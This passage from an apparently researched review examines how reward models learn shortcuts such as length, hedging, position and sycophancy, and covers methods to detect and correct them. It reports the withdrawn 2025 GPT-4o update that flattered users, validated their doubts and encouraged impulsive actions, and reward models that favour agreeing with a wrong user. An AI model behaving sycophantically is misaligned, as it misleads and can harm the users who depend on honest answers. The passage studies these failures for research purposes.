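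In a grid world where the agent also had to avoid lava, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning, using the same number of questions. Most of the difference came from how often training failed completely. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary training needed about ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues kept label noise fairly low and note that IMPEC may be sensitive to it. A mistaken comparison could put a trajectory in the wrong place and create many wrong preferences.

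Another approach is to ask raters for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained robots to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task. The researchers swapped the colours for the test. Their method, ReCouPLe, converts a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. One version trains the model so that the part of the reward along that direction accounts for each preference, and the rest of the reward is equal for the two trajectories being compared.

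In a task of picking up a cube, with camera images as input, an ordinary reward model was 83.3% accurate with the original colours and 16.7% accurate after the colours were swapped. Training on four tasks together, two with large red cubes and two with large blue ones, raised accuracy after the swap to 53.3%. Adding reasons for the choices raised it to 96.0%. However, a program generated the reasons and they were always correct, whereas people may not know or report the real reason for a choice. The method has been tested only in simulation.

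### Creature words in ChatGPT

The robots' reward models had only a few dozen inputs, but chatbots can also acquire an odd habit from a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the original frequencies, so the words may still have been rare.

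A larger increase after GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional style with instructions to be playful. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other answers. The instructions could account for some of this difference, so the company also examined the rewards used in training.

OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, but OpenAI doesn't report by how much. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the outputs again would show whether the reward favoured the words themselves.

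OpenAI calls the source of these scores a "reward signal" and doesn't say how it worked. It could have been a model trained on preference pairs, a language model that judged answers against a written description, or something else. The case therefore shows that the reward correlated with a spurious feature, but not that the reward was learned from comparisons.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy personality instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI concludes that the model had carried the style over to other contexts, and that training on its outputs may have reinforced it. Developers often train later models on text from earlier ones, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll",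 "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

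### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A year earlier, a change in rewards may have had more serious effects. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

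OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal was.

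Adding a second reward can make training favour answers that the original reward penalises, even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose that the primary reward takes 1 point off a sycophantic answer and the user-feedback reward adds 2 points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a sycophantic answer loses 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2, so training makes such answers more common. Users could plausibly favour answers that agree with them, as some raters in earlier studies did. However, OpenAI did not publish the weights or measure the effect of each change separately.

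OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the positive evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

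The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because the two used similar information. OpenAI says its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on such ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The robots' reward models likewise did well on test pairs from the same source as their training pairs. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results were good.

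### How well the causes are established

The robot experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect. Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, trained a comparison policy on it and changed one factor at a time, so when removing the distractors from Reacher improved the policy, they could attribute the improvement to that change. But they chose tasks that showed the problem, so their results don't show how common it is. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the reward learned from their two larger datasets was more or less aligned with the true one, probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. Their reward models were also small networks without pretraining.

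OpenAI's cases involve widely used products, but the evidence comes from the company's own investigations of data that outsiders can't examine. The audit does at least link the creature words to a particular reward. The fall in mentions after the Nerdy personality ended adds little evidence, because removing the instructions to be playful could have reduced mentions even if the reward had no effect. The parallel rise with and without those instructions is consistent with transfer, but creature words in shared training data could also have caused it.

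The cause of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update is less certain. OpenAI undid all the changes at once when it restored the old version, so the improvement doesn't reveal whether user ratings, memory, newer data or a combination of them was responsible. Shapira and colleagues' results with public reward models make user ratings a plausible cause, since optimisation increased sycophancy where those models gave agreement higher scores. To test this directly, OpenAI would have to repeat the update's training without the user-feedback reward and keep everything else the same.

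## How shortcuts are detected

Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal a shortcut if those pairs share the training data's correlations, and a separate benchmark can miss one too. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that removed a length-related signal from Skywork-Qwen-8B, a recent reward model. The correction raised the model's accuracy on maths problems with long correct solutions from 71.0% to 81.4%, but its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 stayed at 85.4%.

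If researchers suspect that a reward model relies on a particular feature, they can change that feature in a response and see whether the score changes. Otherwise, they first need to find candidate features. They can do this by measuring counterfactual memorisation, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, or by examining the reward model's scores, its internal state or the data.

### Counterfactual pairs for five features

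Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five suspected shortcuts: length, structure (such as lists), technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote its answers to contain more of the feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were mostly research questions, where a vague answer is clearly worse. Three people judged each pair of answers, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

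The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork dataset, and also had three proprietary chatbots judge them. They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the response with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree

The reward models preferred the response with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with people in 39.4%. Both measures are needed because the first alone can make a preference that people share look like a bias. For example, the models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15%.

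Reward models and people chose the sycophantic answer about equally often, yet they disagreed on about 41% of pairs. Two judges who each choose the sycophantic answer half the time, independently, would disagree on about half of the pairs. A high rate of disagreement, or miscalibration, therefore doesn't show that a model overvalues a feature, and noise in the human votes raises the rate further. The chatbot judges were more clearly biased, preferring the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

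To find the direction of the disagreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the feature difference in each pair of responses with which response was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human preferences and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. People slightly preferred answers with less of these features, while the reward model preferred answers with more. This difference in sign matters more than the ratio of the correlations, which the paper summarises by calling the features nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's.

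The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for structure. The imbalance for jargon is small, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon test pairs. The test may account for part of this contrast. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between two responses, so raters who overlooked jargon in ordinary data may have objected to it in the test.

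### Correcting for the side effects of rewriting

One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to change only one feature of a response. The original answer is a short sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the hormone cortisol and says only that people "may" benefit, so it differs from the original in content, jargon and hedging as well as length. A language model rewriting a text may also correct typos or make the tone more formal, whatever the instruction was.

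To reduce such side effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method that Reber and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model rewrites the response to add the feature, then rewrites the result to take the feature out again. The estimated effect of the feature is the average of

r(rewritten with the feature) − r(rewritten again without it)

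RATE's formula doesn't use the original response's score. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 3.0, a longer rewrite of it scores 4.2, and that rewrite, shortened again, scores 3.9. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original would suggest that the added length raised the score by 1.2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives 0.3 points, because the other 0.9 came from changes that both rewrites share, such as the corrected typos.

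The method assumes that the two rewrites have the same side effects. Changes that are added and removed along with the feature do not cancel out. If the longer version adds a useful fact and the shortened one drops it, the 0.3 points still reflect both length and content. The estimate will be too small if the second rewrite does not remove all of the extra length.

### Known biases in recent reward models

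*One Bias After Another* tested for several known biases in the 2023 DeBERTa model and four recent reward models, three from Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI.

For the length test, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B solve a set of school maths problems 100 times each. They kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded each correct solution to nearly three times its length. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one. The last column gives the result after a correction explained below.

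| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it usually preferred the correct one if it was much longer. The four recent models instead preferred the wrong solution more often when the correct one was too long, which reduced their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. The paper suggests that their developers overcorrected for the preference for length.

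This penalty is surprising, because the same models' scores barely correlated with length among ordinary solutions to such problems. The models may penalise only solutions that are far longer than usual, or they may be responding to something else in the rewritten solutions, such as mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B added along with the extra explanation. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it compares each verbose solution with the original, whereas RATE would first rewrite the verbose solution back to a concise one.

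The bias against uncertainty was more consistent. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models and four sets of questions. The drop was smallest for DeBERTa (9.4 points) and largest for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (30.6). On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

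Designers may reasonably want a plain correct answer to score higher than a hedged one, but a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, and hedging should raise the score of a wrong answer. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong maths answer above the plain version in only 0.7% of cases. On the same questions, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time, so the penalty for hedging had little to do with whether the model had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one.

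The test for position bias listed four possible answers in the prompt and varied the position of the correct one. An unbiased model would be equally accurate at every position. On maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 to 17.2 points for the recent models. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, it was only 0.8 to 5.3 points for the recent models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a labelled list, DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the recent models favoured the first over the last. Reward models rarely score multiple-choice answers in practice, so the bias probably matters most for prompts that offer several options.

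To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so uncertainty alone would not explain a preference for a wrong suggestion. Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases, AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

### Testing whether a bias lies along one direction

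The correction in the table also tests how a reward model represents a bias. Let h be the reward model's internal state at the end of a response, written as a list of numbers. To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged h over verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to have length 1. The resulting direction, p, is a linear probe. They then removed it from the internal state of every response:

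h_null = h − α(p·h)p

When α is 1, this is called a null-space projection, and the new state has no component along p. The final layer then scores h_null instead of h. For example, if h = (5, 5) and p = (0.6, 0.8), then p·h = 7 and h_null = (0.8, −0.6). A final layer with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives h a score of 7.5 and h_null a score of 0.5.

If the final layer's weights are w, the projection lowers the score by α(p·h)(w·p). When the final layer ignores the direction p, w·p is zero and the score doesn't change. A probe can find information about length in the internal state even if that information doesn't affect the reward, and the projection tests whether it does.

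Removing the length direction recovered most of the accuracy that three of the recent models had lost on verbose solutions. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, which suggests its earlier success on them came entirely from length. The same method reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by no more than 0.8 points for any of the biases.

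A direction found on one kind of text may not work on another. For open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built new length probes from the longest and shortest responses to similar prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, these probes reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04.

The same experiment shows that the choice of statistic can hide a bias. A correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the correlation pooled across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, so a developer who checked only that number would think the problem was solved. Among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was still 0.116, slightly larger than without correction.

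To test whether each bias lies along a single direction, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of response using h. They then removed the direction it used and trained another classifier. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random response of one kind above a random response of the other, so 0.5 is chance. If one direction contains all the linear information, the second classifier's AUC should be close to 0.5.

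| Groups to separate | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and plain answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the correct answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong user and with a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The paper concludes that one direction mostly captures length, hedging and position, which it calls low-complexity biases, but not sycophancy and model style, which it calls high-complexity biases. The results for hedging and position fit this division well. Length fits less well, because the second classifier still reached 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model.

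The evidence for model style is weaker than the paper suggests. In four of the five reward models, the second classifier's AUC for style was below 0.54, as low as for position. For style, unlike position, even the first classifier was only moderately accurate. This could mean that the reward models represent style nonlinearly, or just that the styles were hard to tell apart.

For sycophancy, the classifier had a different task. It had to distinguish agreement with a user who was wrong from agreement with a user who was right, rather than agreement from disagreement. Its low AUC means that the reward models represent the two kinds of agreement similarly, so removing one is likely to remove the other.

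On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning and knowledge questions, the projection reduced the share of cases where Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a wrong suggestion, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced the share where a correct suggestion led to the right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the projection made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often.

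Stated confidence can also be hard to separate from useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but setting α to 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full projection reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13. The direction evidently contained information about correctness as well as a bias towards confident labels.

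### Scoring every one-word answer

Every test described so far started with a feature that someone already suspected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looks for unsuspected ones. It uses ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question (a token is a word or a fragment of one). For a question about the greatest thing ever, this meant about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so it can include answers that nobody would have thought to test.

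The reward models tended to overvalue common tokens. A word's frequency in ordinary text has little to do with whether it names something great, so frequency is a plausible shortcut. Christian and colleagues also found that the models systematically gave low scores to mentions of some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people, which they suggest may be an unintended result of training models to be harmless. If these words appeared mostly in harmful responses, a reward model could learn to penalise the words themselves. In a small Gemma reward model, the lowest-scoring tokens included "pathologist" alongside slurs and words for violence. This also looks more like an association with certain words than a judgment about the answer.

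The rankings differed considerably between models, even models from the same developer, so a sweep of one reward model is little help in predicting the results for another. The method also can't detect a preference for length, lists or hedging, since these need more than one token. Checking every two-token answer for a Llama 3 model would mean scoring about 16 billion answers. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for longer sequences with high and low scores, but this doesn't check every possible sequence.

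### Regression on many features

Researchers can also annotate responses with a long list of features and use a regression to estimate which ones affect the reward. The features have to be on the list, but nobody needs to guess which of them matter. The input is a set of scored responses with a value for every feature, and the model to fit is

reward = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₖfₖ

When a regression predicts reward from a list of features, each coefficient, sometimes called the feature's imprint, estimates how much the reward changes when that feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Sharma and colleagues used a similar regression on 23 features to explain human choices. Fitting the same features to both the human choices and the reward model's choices would show which features the model relies on more than its raters did.

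A regression can't account for features that are missing from the list. Suppose the reward is 2 points per relevant fact, and every fact takes 50 words. If the list includes length but not the number of facts, the regression will estimate that 50 extra words add 2 points, even though padding would earn nothing. Adding the number of facts to the list won't help if that number always rises in step with length, so researchers would need counterfactual pairs to separate the two.

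*One Bias After Another* tests for model style with a simpler version that examines one feature at a time. The researchers took 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts and measured each response's log-probability per byte of text under ten language models. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value. The difference is high if a response is unusually typical of that model. Finally, they correlated this difference with the reward.

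The average size of the correlations was only 0.08 to 0.12, but all five reward models favoured responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. According to the paper, reward models may have learned to reward the styles of language models common in preference data. This can't explain the result for DeBERTa, which dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 was released. Responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better. The correlations also pool different prompts, so they may partly reflect which prompts received high rewards.

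### Patterns that a language model proposes

A language model can also supply the list of features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model examples from a dataset without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns. The model also wrote a short program for each pattern to check whether a text contains it. The researchers ran these programs on the data to find which patterns accompany a label, and kept only those that passed a statistical test in two separate parts of the data.

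One detection method measures the association between a pattern and a label with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For RewardBench2, the method took the benchmark's prompts with their chosen and rejected responses and produced a list of patterns for each of the six subsets. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being chosen. In the subset that tests whether responses stay focused, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected response. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the test.

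Ravuru and Srivastava present these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they didn't test any reward model on this data, so the odds ratios describe only the benchmark. They are still useful because a reward model with the same preferences would score high on the benchmark whether or not it could judge quality. Not every pattern is spurious. When a user makes a harmful request, the designers often want a refusal, and an apology is a common way to refuse.

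The researchers' work on text classifiers shows why a model must be tested separately from its data. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then used a language model to edit the sentences, removing a pattern without changing the correct answer. For nine of the ten patterns found in the data, removal significantly reduced BERT's predicted probability of the associated label. The same was true of only six in RoBERTa. In film reviews, patterns based on positive or negative words were associated with particular labels, with odds ratios averaging about 5, but removing them did not significantly change the predictions for any of the 13 tested.

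UNMASK can only find features that a short program can check, which excludes most differences in tone, topic or meaning. The lack of patterns in the subset on precise instructions could mean that it contains no shortcuts, or that its shortcuts are too subtle to express as a program.

### Explanations tested by rewriting

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences in ordinary language. The language model receives a prompt and two responses, with the higher-scoring one identified, and writes a few short descriptions of what may have raised that response's score, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

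To test an explanation, a second language model adds the feature it describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation succeeds if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. He and colleagues used DPO to train the model that writes the explanations, with successful explanations as the chosen responses and unsuccessful ones as the rejected responses.

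For one reward model, FsfairX, the best explainer succeeded in both directions 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training. The rate stayed below 50% for all three reward models in the study. Yet a language model given the same explainer's descriptions matched them to the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. So most of the descriptions identified a real difference between the responses, but about half the time that difference did not affect the reward as expected.

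From 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases:

- padding that adds length without content
- polished or technical wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning related uses that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Length and assertiveness were already known as possible shortcuts, but a developer might not have thought to test for repeated details or precise uncertainty. The listed features are hypotheses, since 50 pairs are too few to show how often each one affects the reward or by how much.

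The rewrites can also mislead by changing more than the feature being tested. Two language models rated their quality above 9 out of 10 on average, but one of the paper's own examples clearly has this problem. The user asks why waves are always on land, and a response supposedly earns a high reward by inviting the user to say which kind of wave they mean. Adding this invitation to the weaker response raised its reward by 2.5 points, but the rewrite also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which could account for much of the gain. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered its reward by only 0.3 points. The test counts this as a success because it ignores the size of the change.

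RewardExplainer describes differences between two responses, so it can't detect a feature that both share. If a policy begins every answer with the same compliment, comparing its answers won't show how much the compliment raises the reward model's score.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for features in the reward model's internal state instead of its responses. It is a network trained to reconstruct the state h from a large collection of directions, using only a few of them for any one text:

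h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

The autoencoder takes a large set of unlabeled internal states and produces a list of directions, along with how active each one is in each text. A person or a language model then reads the texts where a direction is most active and tries to name what they have in common. If the autoencoder uses the same state as the final layer, the contribution of a direction dₖ to the reward is approximately aₖ(w·dₖ). Researchers can therefore rank the directions by their effect on the score before knowing what any of them means.

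Two projects cited by He and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in reward models, and one of them focused on safety. But when researchers already know which feature they are looking for, a simpler method may work better. *One Bias After Another* notes that the most accurate detector in AxBench, a benchmark for methods that detect and control concepts in language models, was the difference between two averages. The paper used the same kind of probe for length. Simple methods also outperformed sparse autoencoders in AxBench. These results concern named concepts in ordinary language models, so they do not measure how well an autoencoder finds unexpected features in a reward model.

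Sparse autoencoders can miss anything the reconstruction leaves out. They may also spread one property over several directions, each with a small effect on the reward, so none stands out in the ranking. Even when a direction has a large effect, its name is a guess based on examples. A direction that is active in long answers might represent length, detail or a formal tone, and finding out which requires counterfactual pairs.

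## What happens when a shortcut is removed

Attempts to remove shortcuts also test the explanations for them. If a shortcut comes from an imbalance in the data, adding pairs that counter it should weaken the shortcut. If the shortcut develops during training, a correction should work better when it adapts as the model trains. Several corrections raise accuracy on pairs where a spurious feature favours the wrong response. However, removing the reward for one feature can also change other features of the policy's answers, or make the answers worse, and few studies measure enough to detect these effects.

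### Adding ties to the data

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. A random draw decides which response counts as chosen, so the feature wins as often as it loses. If the scores in a tie differ by z, the average loss over the two possible labels is

½[−log sigmoid(z)] + ½[−log sigmoid(−z)] ≈ 0.693 + z²/8

This is smallest when the scores are equal. The responses differ only in the spurious feature, so the model can reduce the loss only by giving that feature less weight. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the training data, the equilibrium equation becomes

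(Σ + ((1 − α)/α) Σ_tie) θ = (2/β)μ

Here Σ_tie is the second-moment matrix of the ties, which is zero except for the spurious features. The right-hand side is the same as before, so the only effect of the ties is to increase the spurious second moments. In the earlier two-feature example, increasing the spurious second moment by 2 gives

θ_intended + 0.4 θ_spurious = 0.10

0.4 θ_intended + 3 θ_spurious = 0.06

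The spurious weight falls from about 0.024 to 0.007, and the intended weight rises from about 0.090 to 0.097. This requires two ties for every ordinary pair if ties and ordinary pairs differ equally in the spurious feature. If the ties differ twice as much in that feature, one tie for every two ordinary pairs is enough, because a tie's effect grows with the square of the difference.

A reward model still learns the spurious feature early in training when the data includes ties. Before the first update, all scores are equal and the gradients from the ties cancel on average, so the ordinary pairs increase the spurious weight. The ties counteract this only once the weight is no longer zero.

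In the experiment with a small neural network, using ties for a quarter of the training pairs raised accuracy on pairs where the correlation was reversed from about 25% to 70%. Ties had little effect when the training set was small. In the hotel experiment with Llama, 70% of the pairs were ties.

| Spurious details in the test pairs | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with value, as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
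| Unrelated to value | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

With ties, the model did better when the details favoured the worse hotel than when they were unrelated to value. A small remaining reliance on the details could explain this. Details that consistently favour the worse hotel would narrow the gap between the hotels' scores, but the better hotel would still score higher. Unrelated details would add noise, which could reverse the order when the hotels are close in value.

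These results support the explanation based on averages over the data, but ties were easy to make in this setting. The researchers invented the hotels, so they knew each one's true value and which details were spurious. They also tested only choices between two descriptions, not text that the model wrote, and only the spurious details they had planted. For ordinary responses, a developer would have to find or write pairs of roughly equal quality. Moya and colleagues say that near-ties also work, but that nobody has found a systematic way to make ties at scale.

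### Changing the loss

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, keep the data and change the loss. (They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset.) For each pair, the loss is

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two additions. K is a kernel, a measure of how similar the two responses are in a list of suspected shortcuts. It is 1 if they match on every listed feature and close to 0 if they differ greatly. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each listed feature, calculated over a batch of training examples.

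The first addition gives more influence to pairs that the listed features can't explain. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the ordinary loss multiplies the pair's gradient by 0.27. With λ₁ = 1 and K = 1, the factor rises to 0.5.

The second addition penalises the reward model when its reward rises or falls with a listed feature, but even an accurate reward model can incur this penalty. Suppose that correctness and length have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4. A reward that measured only correctness would then have a correlation of 0.4 with length. The reward model could remove that correlation by subtracting 0.4 points for each unit of length, so a strong penalty could produce a bias against long answers.

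Developers need to list the features in advance and have a way to measure each one, such as a word count or a language model's judgment. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on several kinds of data unlike the training data, and they report that policies trained on the reward used shortcuts less. Better accuracy on unfamiliar data is only indirect evidence about features missing from the list.

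In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of pairs in which the current reward model responds to surface features. Before training, they apply simple rules to make altered copies of each chosen response, for example with the formatting removed. During training, they replace the chosen response with each copy and measure how much its lead over the rejected response changes. A pair's sensitivity is the average size of this change, plus a penalty if any copies score below the rejected response. The method then multiplies the pair's loss by

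max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If removing bold text cuts a response's lead from 2 points to 1.4, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair counts 40% as much as usual.

The researchers trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, where the wrong response in each hard pair has the more elaborate style. DynaCF raised accuracy on these pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, with almost no change on easy pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model no longer tended to prefer the wrong response but still did no better than chance.

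Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard pairs to 38.5%, below the result without any correction. A single measurement after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results. This fits the view that reliance on a shortcut develops during training. An untrained reward model's scores carry little information, so early measurements probably led to the wrong pairs being given less weight.

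DynaCF weakens the evidence for a shortcut but, unlike ties, adds no evidence against it. A pair without a valid altered copy keeps its full weight, so the method can miss any shortcut that the rules don't change. Liu and colleagues did not test it on reward models used to train policies.

### How removing one feature can affect another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias often moves the problem to a correlated feature. How this happens depends on whether developers retrain the reward model or edit its scores.

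As an example of retraining, suppose that length and formatting each have a second moment of 1, with a cross moment of 0.5. Chosen responses lead by an average of 0.03 in both features, and neither feature is related to correctness. With β equal to 1, the equilibrium equation gives each feature a weight of 0.04. Adding ties that differ only in length, increasing its second moment by 2, lowers the weight on length to 0.011 but raises the weight on formatting to 0.055. The weight on formatting rises because formatting still helps predict the winner and length now contributes less to that prediction. If the ties instead vary both features independently, both weights fall to 0.017.

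Editing the scores, by contrast, can leave the weights on all other features unchanged. Suppose that a reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and correctness. In the starting model's responses, length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with correctness, while confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. If all three follow a joint normal distribution and β is 1, deleting the reward for length has two side effects on the optimised policy. Average confidence rises from 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations above the starting model, and average correctness falls from 1.2 to 1.0. This happens even though the rewards for confidence and correctness are unchanged, because training now favours long answers less, and those tended to be less confident and more often correct.

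Removing a feature by retraining moves weight to features that are positively correlated with it, while removing it by editing makes the policy show more of the features that are negatively correlated with it. The edit lowers quality only if the removed feature was partly a sign of quality, as length often is.

*Reward Bias Substitution* defines bias substitution as a correction that changes the average amount of another spurious feature in the policy's responses, in either direction, without improving true quality. The paper's main proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test data. The table gives the results for β = 1, with an illustrative correlation of 0.1 in the third row.

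| Removed feature's correlation with the other spurious feature | Its correlation with quality | Change in the other spurious feature | Change in quality | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The label "bias substitution" is misleading for this row, because the other spurious feature becomes less common. Quality falls only because the removed feature was somewhat correlated with quality.

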